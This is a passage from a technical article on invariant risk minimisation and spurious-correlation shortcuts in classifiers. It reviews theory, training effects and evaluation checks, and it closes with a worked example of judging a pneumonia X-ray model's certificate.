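| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 8.38 | 1.47 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

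The background's share of the weights tends to zero, but only as fast as 1/log *t*. At time 100, the classifier is right on all four combinations of animal and background, but it would fail on exceptions if the background signal became 2.7 times as strong. At time 1,000,000, it would still be right on them with a signal up to 8.8 times as strong.

Nagarajan and colleagues also prove a converse, that linear classifiers trained this way do not rely on the spurious feature when an easy task has neither kind of skew.

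### The IRMv1 penalty also favours large margins

Adding an invariance penalty need not change which classifier training selects. Wald and colleagues prove this for IRMv1 in an appendix. They consider linear classifiers that minimise the sum of the average loss, the IRMv1 penalty and a small weight-decay term. As the weight decay shrinks to zero, the direction of the solution can converge only to the maximum-margin classifier for the pooled data, which is also the classifier that training selects without the penalty.

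The proof depends on the loss and the penalty both shrinking roughly exponentially as the margins grow. Both approach zero only as the margins grow, so the weights grow without limit as weight decay vanishes. Once the weights are large enough, if two classifiers have weight vectors with the same norm, the one with the larger minimum margin has both the lower loss and the lower penalty, whatever the penalty's weight λ.

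In the original cow example, with weight vectors of length 20, the maximum-margin classifier has a margin of 13.1 on every picture and the animal-only classifier has a margin of 7.7. The maximum-margin classifier follows the background, yet its IRMv1 penalty in each environment is about 16,000 times smaller than the animal-only classifier's (about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ compared with 1.2 × 10⁻⁵).

The theorem describes the minimisers of the objective but does not prove that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reaches them. The IRMv1 penalty is not convex, so the methods Soudry and colleagues used do not apply. In Wald and colleagues' simulations, however, IRMv1 without weight decay ended very close to the maximum-margin classifier, as did V-REx. CORAL and MMD did not maximise the margin, but they still separated the training data with a sizeable margin.

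### Penalties that resist memorisation

The bias towards large margins matters once a model has separated the training data, but a strong penalty may prevent it from doing so. Arjovsky suggested in 2019 that invariance could still help overparameterised models. SGD tends to reach the simpler of the available solutions, such as one that uses the texture of grass rather than the shape of a cow. If it takes less data to detect that grass is an unstable predictor than to learn the shape of a cow, an invariance penalty could steer training away from grass before the model has fitted all the training data.

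Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, examined this possibility for training data with mislabelled examples. They first show why label noise makes ordinary training more likely to use a shortcut. Suppose the core feature determines the true label, the shortcut matches it in a share γ of *n* examples, and random errors flip a share η of the labels. A classifier based on the core feature must memorise the η*n* flipped examples. One based on the shortcut must memorise the unflipped exceptions and the flipped examples where the shortcut matched the true label, so the difference is

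*n*(1 − γ)(1 − η) + *n*γη − *n*η = *n*(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)

With 1,000 examples and γ = 0.95, a model that uses the shortcut must memorise 50 more examples without label noise, but only 25 more if errors flip a quarter of the labels. If the shortcut also needs smaller weights on the feature itself, noise can make it the shorter solution overall. In simulations with γ = 0.99, ERM classified minority examples almost perfectly without label noise, but did much worse as the noise increased.

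For IRMv1, Qiao and Low compare the gradient on an example with the one from ERM. If the label is +1, the output is φ and σ is the logistic function, the IRMv1 gradient equals the ERM gradient multiplied by

1 − 2λφ(1 − σ(φ))(1 − φσ(φ))

A negative value means that training moves the output back towards zero. With λ = 100, the value is negative for outputs between about 0.01 and 1.26, so a network has to cross this range before it can classify the example with confidence. Above 1.26, the value is positive again, and both the loss and the penalty fall as the output grows, which agrees with the result of Wald and colleagues. The formula is exact only for an environment with one example, because the real penalty averages the derivatives in an environment before squaring them.

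In an experiment on Colored MNIST with 25% label noise, ERM severely memorised the mislabelled images, but IRMv1 and V-REx did not, even after 20,000 training steps. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the penalties vanished while the networks still used colour, so resistance to memorisation evidently depends on penalty strength and other training details.

The advantage did not carry over to more realistic data. This table shows worst-group accuracy after Qiao and Low flipped 10% of the training labels. In the versions marked with a plus sign, two environments differ slightly in the strength of the shortcut. In the others, each of the four groups is an environment.

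| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds+ | 64.6% | 63.3% | 66.6% |
| CelebA+ | 65.4% | 62.4% | 69.9% |
| Waterbirds | 61.4% | 58.8% | 59.2% |
| CelebA | 63.1% | 59.3% | 60.2% |

V-REx did better than ERM on two datasets and worse on two, and IRMv1 did worse on all four. Qiao and Low suggest that pretrained networks need fewer training steps and so memorise less, which leaves little memorisation for the penalties to prevent. They also note that the strength of the shortcut differs by less than 2 percentage points between the two environments in each of Waterbirds+ and CelebA+, compared with 10 points in Colored MNIST.

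### The order in which a network learns features

In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model, SGD favours a shortcut without memorising anything. Their June 2026 proof attributes this to early training, when the weights on both features grow by similar proportions at each step, but the shortcut's weights also get an additive increase about √*d* times as large as the XOR feature's, where *d* is the number of inputs. The proportional growth then compounds the difference.

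The proof assumes small initial weights, a small learning rate, a sufficiently wide network and large batches of fresh examples. The minority's share λ must also shrink faster than 1/log *d* as the number of inputs *d* grows. Only the later phase, in which the shortcut suppresses the XOR feature, needs this last assumption.

If λ stays constant, the minority examples eventually limit the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a simplified network with one unit, in which the shortcut stops growing when the margin reaches log((1 − λ)/λ). From then on, the weight on the XOR feature grows at the rate

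2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ)

With a learning rate of 0.05 and an initial XOR weight of 0.001, the XOR feature would overtake the shortcut after about 370 steps if the minority made up 10% of the data, 1,700 steps if it made up 1%, and 11,400 steps if it made up 0.1%.

This calculation leaves out the effect of the growing XOR feature on the margins, and there is no proof yet for a full network. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough minority, several units began to learn XOR at around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. The weight on the shortcut fell but did not disappear. The same network can therefore rely on the shortcut entirely if training stops early, and only partly if it stops later.

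### Large learning rates

Some training choices favour the core feature. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks with different learning rates on artificial data, coloured and combined images, CelebA and Waterbirds. Higher learning rates generally made the networks more robust, until training became unstable. The improvement appeared in several architectures, including a pretrained transformer on CelebA.

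In most of these experiments, training continued until the network classified every training example correctly, so the more and less robust networks had the same training accuracy. They differed in how much they used the core feature.

Barsbey and colleagues propose an explanation based on confident mistakes. Large learning rates make a network's outputs grow quickly. If the network is using the shortcut by then, its errors on the exceptions, where the shortcut fails, produce a very large loss. Suppose 2.5% of examples are exceptions, as in their version of Colored MNIST, and the network follows the shortcut with outputs of ±1. The exceptions then account for about 10% of the total logistic loss. With outputs of ±5, they account for about 95%, so most of the gradient comes from them. With a small learning rate, the network may instead memorise the exceptions gradually while still using the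 shortcut.

Across their datasets, test accuracy correlated strongly with the exceptions' peak share of the loss during training. This correlation supports the explanation but does not rule out others, and Barsbey and colleagues call their account far from complete. The mechanism also requires exceptions, so it would not help with a shortcut that always matches the label in training.

### Batches from one environment at a time

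How training presents the environments can also matter. *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance* (Xu, Gu and Fang, 2024) studies *matrix sensing*, the problem of recovering an unknown matrix from weighted sums of its entries. In the paper's version, the matrix is the sum of an invariant part and a spurious part that varies between environments. The spurious part does not average to zero, so SGD on pooled data learns the invariant part plus that average. The paper proves that SGD can recover the invariant part alone if each batch comes from a single environment and the steps are large.

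The mechanism is visible in a single direction of the matrix. Their model represents the strength of the signal in that direction as *u*², and each step updates *u* to

*u* · (1 + η(*s* − *u*²))

where η is the step size and *s* the true strength in the current environment. While *u* is small, each step multiplies it by about 1 + η*s*.

In a simple example with two environments, the invariant signal has strength 1 in both, while the spurious signal has strength 3 in one and −1 in the other, so both average 1. With a step size of 0.8, the learned invariant signal grows by a factor of 1.8 per step until it reaches the correct strength. The learned spurious signal is multiplied by 3.4 in one environment and by 0.2 in the other. After one step in each, it is at 68% of its original size, so it dies out.

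With pooled batches, the model would respond to the average strength of 1 and learn the spurious signal as readily as the invariant one. The spurious signal would also grow if the steps were small. At a step size of 0.1, the two factors are 1.3 and 0.9, and their product is 1.17. In this example, the spurious signal shrinks only if the step size exceeds 2/3.

If the spurious signal were positive in both environments, both factors would be above 1 and the signal would grow at any step size. Alternating batches would therefore not remove a hospital marker that predicts pneumonia in the same direction at two hospitals, even if its strength differed between them.

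The theorem's formal conditions are much stricter than the example suggests. No step size satisfies them unless the spurious signal is more than 1,536 times as strong as the invariant one in some environment, and its average is less than 1/1,536 of its largest strength. Constants like these are often artefacts of the proof. The theorem also requires the invariant and spurious parts to occupy a few nearly perpendicular directions, and training to stop after a suitable number of steps.

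No single matrix fits environments with different signals, so training here is not choosing among models that fit everything, as it was in the cow example. Xu and colleagues show that the composition of the batches can change what a model learns even when the architecture, loss and available data stay the same.

### What a penalty value leaves out

A trained model's penalty value is therefore hard to interpret without a record of how the model was trained. Data balance, optimiser, learning rate, batch composition and stopping time can all affect how much the model relies on a shortcut. Evidence that one training procedure produced a robust model does not necessarily apply to another procedure that reaches the same penalty.

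Knowing the training procedure can also provide evidence that a model uses a shortcut. If a linear classifier has been trained almost to the maximum margin, exceptions to the suspected shortcut are rare, and the core feature is noisy, the theory predicts that the classifier uses the shortcut. A penalty near zero does not weaken that prediction.

The theorem of Xu and colleagues comes closest to the premise a certificate would need. It bounds the distance between the learned matrix and the invariant one with a probability above 99%, and the bound doesn't require measuring any penalty. But checking the theorem's assumptions requires knowing how the spurious signal varies across environments. For deep networks, the learning-rate experiments give a reason to expect one model to be more robust than another, but they don't bound how much either relies on a shortcut.

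## Checks on held-out data and altered inputs

Shortcuts are easier to detect with data the model was not trained on. Evaluators can compute the invariance criterion on fresh examples from the training environments, measure accuracy in environments kept out of training, or alter the suspected feature and see whether the predictions change. Each check supports a different part of the case for certification.

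### The same criterion on fresh data

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) suggests that the penalties from invariant learning could all be used to measure whether a finished model captures the invariance, but they are poor measures of this when computed on training data. Yoshida and Slavakis found that over the last 50 rounds of training Bayesian IRM on Colored MNIST, the training penalty was unstable although test performance hardly changed.

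Testing on fresh examples from the same environments removes the effect of memorisation, because a network can't have memorised labels it has never seen. The two-phase algorithm of Wald and colleagues also relies on this. But the raw penalty can still be misleading. If two networks have memorised the noisy labels of Colored MNIST, the one that follows the digit on new images has larger derivatives (0.5 in both environments) than the one that follows the colour (0.2 and 0.4).

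Overconfidence causes this, and rescaling the outputs by a single factor across both environments can correct it. A tester can use half of the fresh data to find the best factor, then compute the derivatives on the other half. The outputs shrink to ±0.5 for the digit network and ±0.7 for the colour network. The derivatives become 0 in both environments for the digit network, and −0.07 and +0.07 for the colour network. With 1,000 examples per environment in the second half, the sampling error of the difference between environments is about 0.02, so the colour network's difference of 0.14 would be easy to detect.

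This check supports premise 1, that the measured value reflects the true distributions, but it does not fix a weak criterion (premise 2). The mixed rule of Kamath and colleagues would also pass on fresh data. Testing the full IRM condition would show that the rule fails, but the test would have to distinguish an average label of 0.385 in one environment from 0.5 in the other. Doing so reliably takes roughly 10,000 fresh examples per environment, which give a sampling error of about 0.024.

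Choe, Ham and Park (2020) included fresh data of this kind in an experiment in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They took sentences from film reviews, flipped 25% of the sentiment labels, and ended each sentence with a full stop or an exclamation mark. The mark matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. They trained the reference model on sentences without the added marks.

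| Model | Fresh data, 80% agreement | Fresh data, 90% agreement | Reversed, 10% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.2% | 81.8% | 30.4% |
| IRMv1 | 57.7% | 62.1% | 61.4% |
| Reference model | 58.7% | 65.8% | 61.5% |

Anyone choosing a model by accuracy on fresh data would choose ERM, which is far more accurate in both training environments. The 10.6-point gap between its two scores is a warning sign, but the reference model, which has no shortcut to use, also has a gap of 7.1 points. With only about 291 sentences in each test set, the gap from a single split has a sampling error of about 4 points. A held-out criterion therefore needs plenty of data and a reference model for comparison.

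Fresh data from the training environments also do not help establish premise 3, because a shortcut that is equally reliable in both environments still looks invariant, as Choe and colleagues point out.

Real features are also a problem for invariance tests, because they are rarely equally reliable in every environment. Choe and colleagues used a version of Colored MNIST in which the colour's error rate differed by 10 percentage points between environments. They also varied the label noise between environments, which made the digit a less stable predictor of the label. IRMv1 scored 70.4% on the reversed test set when the noise differed by 5 points, but only about 50% when it differed by 10. With larger differences, it relied more on colour, as ERM does. If a shortcut varies less between two hospitals than the real signs of pneumonia do, it would therefore look like the more invariant feature,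 even on unlimited fresh data.

### How many new environments are enough

Measuring accuracy in a new environment tests the outcome directly instead of inferring it from the training environments. The result is evidence about premise 4, and a failure can also show that premise 3 was false.

Suppose a share *p* of all environments would make the model fail, where failing means falling below an accuracy fixed in advance. If someone draws *k* environments at random, the probability that none of them shows a failure is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5%:

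*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

| Environments tested, no failures | 95% upper bound on the share that would fail |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For larger *k*, the bound is close to 3/*k*. It doesn't depend on the number of patients at each hospital. A million X-rays from five hospitals give a precise estimate of the model's accuracy at each of the five, but the model could still fail at 45% of hospitals.

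The bound also limits only how common failures are, so it doesn't show how bad the worst one could be. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) distinguishes the field's usual theory from work, including IRM, that tries to bound the error in the unseen environment with the most pathological shift. No finite number of random draws can give such a worst-case bound without further assumptions.

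Test environments are seldom random draws from the environments where a model will be used. Hospitals that share data tend to be large teaching hospitals with research staff, and several may belong to one network and use the same scanners. Five such hospitals may provide little more evidence than one. The model will also be used in future environments, with equipment that does not exist yet.

Reusing the test environments weakens the bound further. A model that would fail in 5% of environments has about a 5% chance of passing in 59 of them. If a team tries 20 such models, and they fail in unrelated environments, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. To keep that chance at 5%, the team would need 117 environments.

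### Choosing a model without seeing the test environment

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, showed how much the choice of model matters. They introduced DomainBed and trained 45,900 networks to compare nine algorithms on seven image datasets. They also compared three ways of choosing each algorithm's settings, such as the penalty weight. The table gives average accuracy on Colored MNIST, with each of its three environments used in turn as the test environment.

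| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Validation data from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Validation data from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM's advantage appears only in the last row, which uses information that nobody would have about a new environment. Holding out a training environment avoids using that information, but when there are only two, it leaves one to train on, and IRM needs at least two to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also note that holding out an environment assumes all the environments come from one distribution over environments, the same assumption as in the bound above.

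No algorithm beat ERM's average across all seven datasets by more than one point under any of the three methods. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) attributes part of the poor results to the validation data, which contain the same spurious correlation as the training data and so favour models that use it.

Pretraining creates another problem. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition of domain generalization does not address pretrained weights. A network that has learned from millions of internet pictures may have already seen cartoons, even if the researchers kept the cartoons in their own dataset for testing.

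### One reversed test environment

The usual test on Colored MNIST uses one environment in which the colour is wrong 90% of the time. In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argue that this test can give a "false sense of invariance". They tested models in 19 environments, with colour error rates from 5% to 95%, and reported the average accuracy and the gap in accuracy between the best and worst environments.

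| Method | Average accuracy | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.2% | 90.7 points |
| IRMv1 | 67.1% | 3.4 points |
| IRM-Game | 65.7% | 8.8 points |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.4% | 0.3 points |

IRM-Game trains a separate classifier for each environment on a shared representation, then averages the classifiers. It did better than IRMv1 in the usual test environment but worse in environments where the colour was wrong less than 40% of the time.

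The reversal apparently occurred because IRM-Game over-corrected and used colour in reverse. A fixed classifier has one accuracy on images whose colour matches the label and another on images whose colour doesn't. Its accuracy in any of these environments is a weighted average of the two, so it changes along a straight line as the colour's error rate rises. IRM-Game has the lower average but the higher accuracy at 90%, and the gap between its two figures is large enough that its line must slope upwards. This means it was more accurate when the colour contradicted the label. Such a model scores highly on a single test with reversed colours.

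Training on batches of about 1,000 images instead of all 50,000 reduced IRM-Game's gap to 1.7 points. But the 19 environments differ in only one respect, and because the accuracies lie on a line, two environments would have been enough in principle. The 19 environments test thoroughly for one known shortcut and should not count as 19 random draws. On PACS, where each environment is a different style of picture, the gap was 15.0 points for IRMv1 and 14.3 points for ERM.

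A held-out score also depends on which other environments are in the benchmark. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth environment to Colored MNIST. Worst-case accuracy stayed far below typical accuracy when the new environment's colours followed the usual direction. The gap was much smaller when its colours were reversed, because training then always included at least one reversed environment.

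### What current benchmarks contain

Larger benchmarks have not settled whether invariance methods help. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed revealed that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. The paper also reports that even methods that excel on artificial tasks had substantial drops in performance on WILDS, a collection of ten real-world datasets.

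On many of these benchmarks, plain ERM does best, and models that are more accurate in training environments are also more accurate in new ones. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that this is because the test sets do not include the changes in spurious correlations that would do harm. If so, these results do not show that harmful shortcuts are rare, and good accuracy on such a test set is weak evidence that a model ignores them.

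Averages can also hide the harm when the test set does include it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for coherent subsets in which models with higher training-environment accuracy did worse. Some of these subsets made up over half of the test set. Because the search selects examples that show this pattern, a subset's size doesn't estimate how often a model will fail. But the results show that models can score well overall even when their usual ranking is reversed on a large group of examples.

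Success on one new test set may not carry over to another, either. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. OPT 30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, scored 86.0% on one of these and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. After removing the effect of accuracy on the original task, they found that performance on the same two test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively for another. They could not establish whether the models had seen any of the test sets during pretraining.

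Labels from new environments are expensive, so some methods try to predict a model's accuracy there from unlabelled inputs. According to *ODP-Bench* (2025), current methods of this kind fail on datasets where groups differ by a strong spurious correlation. Checking whether a model relies on shortcuts therefore still seems to require collecting the labels.

### Changing the feature and keeping the rest

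Altering a feature of an input directly tests whether a model uses that feature. If a tool that rates restaurant reviews changes its rating when "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food", it is using the cuisine. Lin and colleagues did the same type of check when they counted the predictions that changed with an image's colour.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the idea a precise form. Let *Z* be the property that should not matter, and let *X*(*z*) be the input as it would have been if *Z* had been *z* and everything else had stayed the same. *Counterfactual invariance* to *Z* means that changing *Z* alone never changes the output of the predictor *f*:

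*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z′*)) for all values *z* and *z′*

This condition applies to each individual input, whereas the criteria used in training compare distributions. Nobody observes both versions of a naturally occurring input, so Veitch and colleagues worked out what the condition implies for ordinary data. These implications depend on the data's causal structure.

Sometimes the label causes the input. For example, a reviewer's opinion of a film, recorded as a star rating, affects the text of the review, as does the film's genre. If 80% of romances and 20% of horror films get good ratings, a perfect predictor that ignores genre will predict good ratings in the same proportions. Its predictions will therefore correlate with genre overall, but will be independent of genre among films with the same true rating. The right condition is that the distribution of predictions matches across genres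 for each true rating, as in equalised odds.

In other tasks the input causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a product review is helpful. Suppose a review counts as helpful if it is well written or about a book. Half of all reviews are well written and, independently, half are about books. Book reviews are always positive, and all other reviews are negative. A predictor that uses only writing quality classifies half the positive reviews and half the negative ones as helpful. Among the reviews that are actually helpful, however, it classifies half the positive ones and all the negative ones as helpful, because a negative review can only be helpful by being well written. The right condition here is that predictions be independent of sentiment across all reviews. Requiring independence within each label would penalise this predictor even though it correctly ignores sentiment.

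That rule holds when a common cause, such as the type of product, links sentiment and helpfulness. If the link instead comes from data selection and is purely spurious, matching given the label is again correct. Choosing a training penalty therefore requires causal knowledge that the data alone may not provide.

Experiments with the language model BERT support the distinction. On MultiNLI, where the intended label shaped the sentences that annotators wrote, the penalty that matches predictions given the label greatly improved accuracy in the worst group, while the other penalty did not help. In another task, predicting whether a reviewed product was clothing, Veitch and colleagues swapped positive and negative adjectives and found that the wrong penalty made the model *more* sensitive to the change.

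Even the right condition is necessary but not sufficient. If changing the cuisine flipped ten predictions from "good" to "bad" and ten from "bad" to "good", the distribution of predictions would stay the same, and only altering the inputs would reveal the twenty changes.

Under further assumptions, counterfactual invariance does support premise 4. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best counterfactually invariant predictor in training remains the best such predictor in other environments with the same causal structure and label proportions. In the case with a common cause, the proof also requires that cause's effect on the label to be additive.

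Altered inputs also have a statistical advantage over new environments, because a tester can draw the inputs at random. If altering 300 random inputs changes none of the model's predictions, then with 95% confidence the alteration changes its prediction on at most about 1% of inputs from that source. This bound applies only to the alteration that the tester made. Swapping adjectives doesn't alter every sign of sentiment, and removing a printed marker from an X-ray doesn't test whether the model relies on how tightly the technician cropped the picture. The check can replace premises 1 to 3 for a named feature, but it provides no evidence about features that nobody thought to change.

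### Shortcuts in language data

Experiments on text show how these checks work together, and how IRM's advantage shrinks as shortcuts become more natural. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, studied natural language inference, the task of judging whether a premise sentence implies a hypothesis sentence. In each experiment, a shortcut agreed with the label more often in one training environment than in the other, and it pointed to the wrong answer in the test examples.

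| Data and shortcut | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of letters, with an added letter | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real sentences, with an added token | 79.2% | 83.5% |
| Real sentences, cues in the hypothesis alone | 62.6% | 65.1% |
| Real sentences, overlap between the two sentences (F1 score) | 62.7 | 64.1 |

In the second row, a model trained without the added tokens scored 88.9%, so IRM recovered less than half of the loss. The differences in the last two rows are about as large as the variation between random seeds. The examples in those rows may also be harder in themselves, since human annotators agreed on them less often.

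Dranker and colleagues built the environments for natural shortcuts by using a deliberately limited model, such as one that was given only the hypothesis, to sort examples by whether the shortcut gave the right answer. This let them set the shortcut's reliability at 70% and 90%. They then tested the trained models on two independent challenge sets, and IRM did no better than ERM on one and worse on the other. IRM had learned to some extent to resist the shortcuts that the environments exposed, but this resistance did not transfer to the challenge sets.

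A more recent study, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, obtained much larger gains in a more controlled setting. It used three text datasets (product reviews, news articles and film plots) and three types of shortcut. In the first, the label determined an added word. In the second, a hidden common cause influenced both the label and the word. In the third, the researchers selected texts so that a natural property, such as length, correlated with the label. The shortcuts were stronger in one training environment than in the other and reversed in the test set.

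IRM was more accurate than ERM on the reversed test set in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On product reviews with label-dependent words, for example, accuracy was 11.7% with ERM and 67.2% with IRM. On data like the training set, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ERM.

The study's design helps to explain the success. The researchers kept DistilBERT, a small language model, frozen and trained only a linear layer of at most about 3,000 weights, usually on tens of thousands of texts. The layer could hardly memorise the texts, so premise 1 was fairly safe, and the researchers had built the environments to satisfy premise 3. They also chose the penalty weight by accuracy on reversed data. In that search, ERM was more accurate than every version of IRM when the shortcut came from a common cause, on all three collections and at every level of label noise. IRM's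 advantage for that kind of shortcut is therefore less secure than the nine comparisons suggest.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* also tested a naturally occurring shortcut, the link between gender and profession in short biographies. Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy on reversed data from 43.4% to 78.8%. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, still worse than guessing.

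The study used film reviews in which the researchers had replaced actors' names. Morgan Freeman usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. To test the model, they inserted the misleading name and measured how much accuracy fell.

| Model | Fall on negative reviews | Fall on positive reviews | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 22.1 points | 15.1 points | 18.6 points |
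| IRM, penalty weight 10 | 17.9 points | 11.4 points | 14.6 points |
| IRM, penalty weight 75 | 12.4 points | −0.1 points | 6.1 points |
| IRM, penalty weight 100 | 14.8 points | −5.1 points | 4.9 points |

The strongest penalty looks best on average because opposite effects in the two classes partly cancel. Under this penalty, the misleading name lowered accuracy on negative reviews more than it did at a weight of 75, but raised accuracy on positive reviews. The model had begun to use the name in reverse for one class, much as IRM-Game apparently did with colour. A tester should therefore count changed predictions, or at least report each class separately.

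### Judging a model with mixed results

Consider an imaginary pneumonia classifier trained with IRMv1 on X-rays from two hospitals. Before testing, its developers decide that accuracy below 80% at any hospital counts as a failure. They then collect these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on training images | 100% |
| IRMv1 penalty on training images | 0.0000002 |
| Accuracy on 1,000 fresh images from each training hospital | 91% and 90% |
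| Accuracy at five new hospitals | 89%, 88%, 87%, 86% and 64% |
| Predictions that change without the bedside marker, training hospitals | 8% |
| Predictions that change without the bedside marker, fifth new hospital | 25% |

The perfect training accuracy means the network fitted every label, including any wrong ones, but it doesn't show which features the network used. The tiny penalty necessarily follows from that accuracy and the large margins, so it adds no information.

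The fresh images show that the network learned something that works on new patients at both hospitals. If the rescaled derivatives also agree within sampling error, that is evidence against a shortcut that is clearly more reliable at one hospital than the other. A network that relies on a marker both hospitals print on X-rays of their sickest patients would still pass both checks.

The four good results at new hospitals are evidence that the model can work elsewhere, but the 64% at the fifth shows that it does not work everywhere. Even if the five hospitals were a random sample, one failure in five would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with failure at up to 66% of hospitals. The low score alone does not prove that the model used a shortcut, since the fifth hospital could have harder cases or less reliable labels.

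Altered images can show whether the network uses the marker. Suppose the fifth hospital also prints the marker on routine X-rays, and removing it from the images there raises accuracy from 64% to 84%. At the training hospitals, removing it lowers accuracy from about 90% to 86%. The network therefore uses the marker, which improves its accuracy at the training hospitals but greatly reduces it at the fifth. The developers should reject the certificate, regardless of the training penalty's value.

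They could mask the marker in every image and retrain the model. The fifth hospital would no longer count as an unseen environment, because its results guided the change, so a fair test would need new hospitals. Even if the model passed at five new hospitals, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate across hospitals would still be 45%. The test with the marker would also not detect reliance on a different shortcut.
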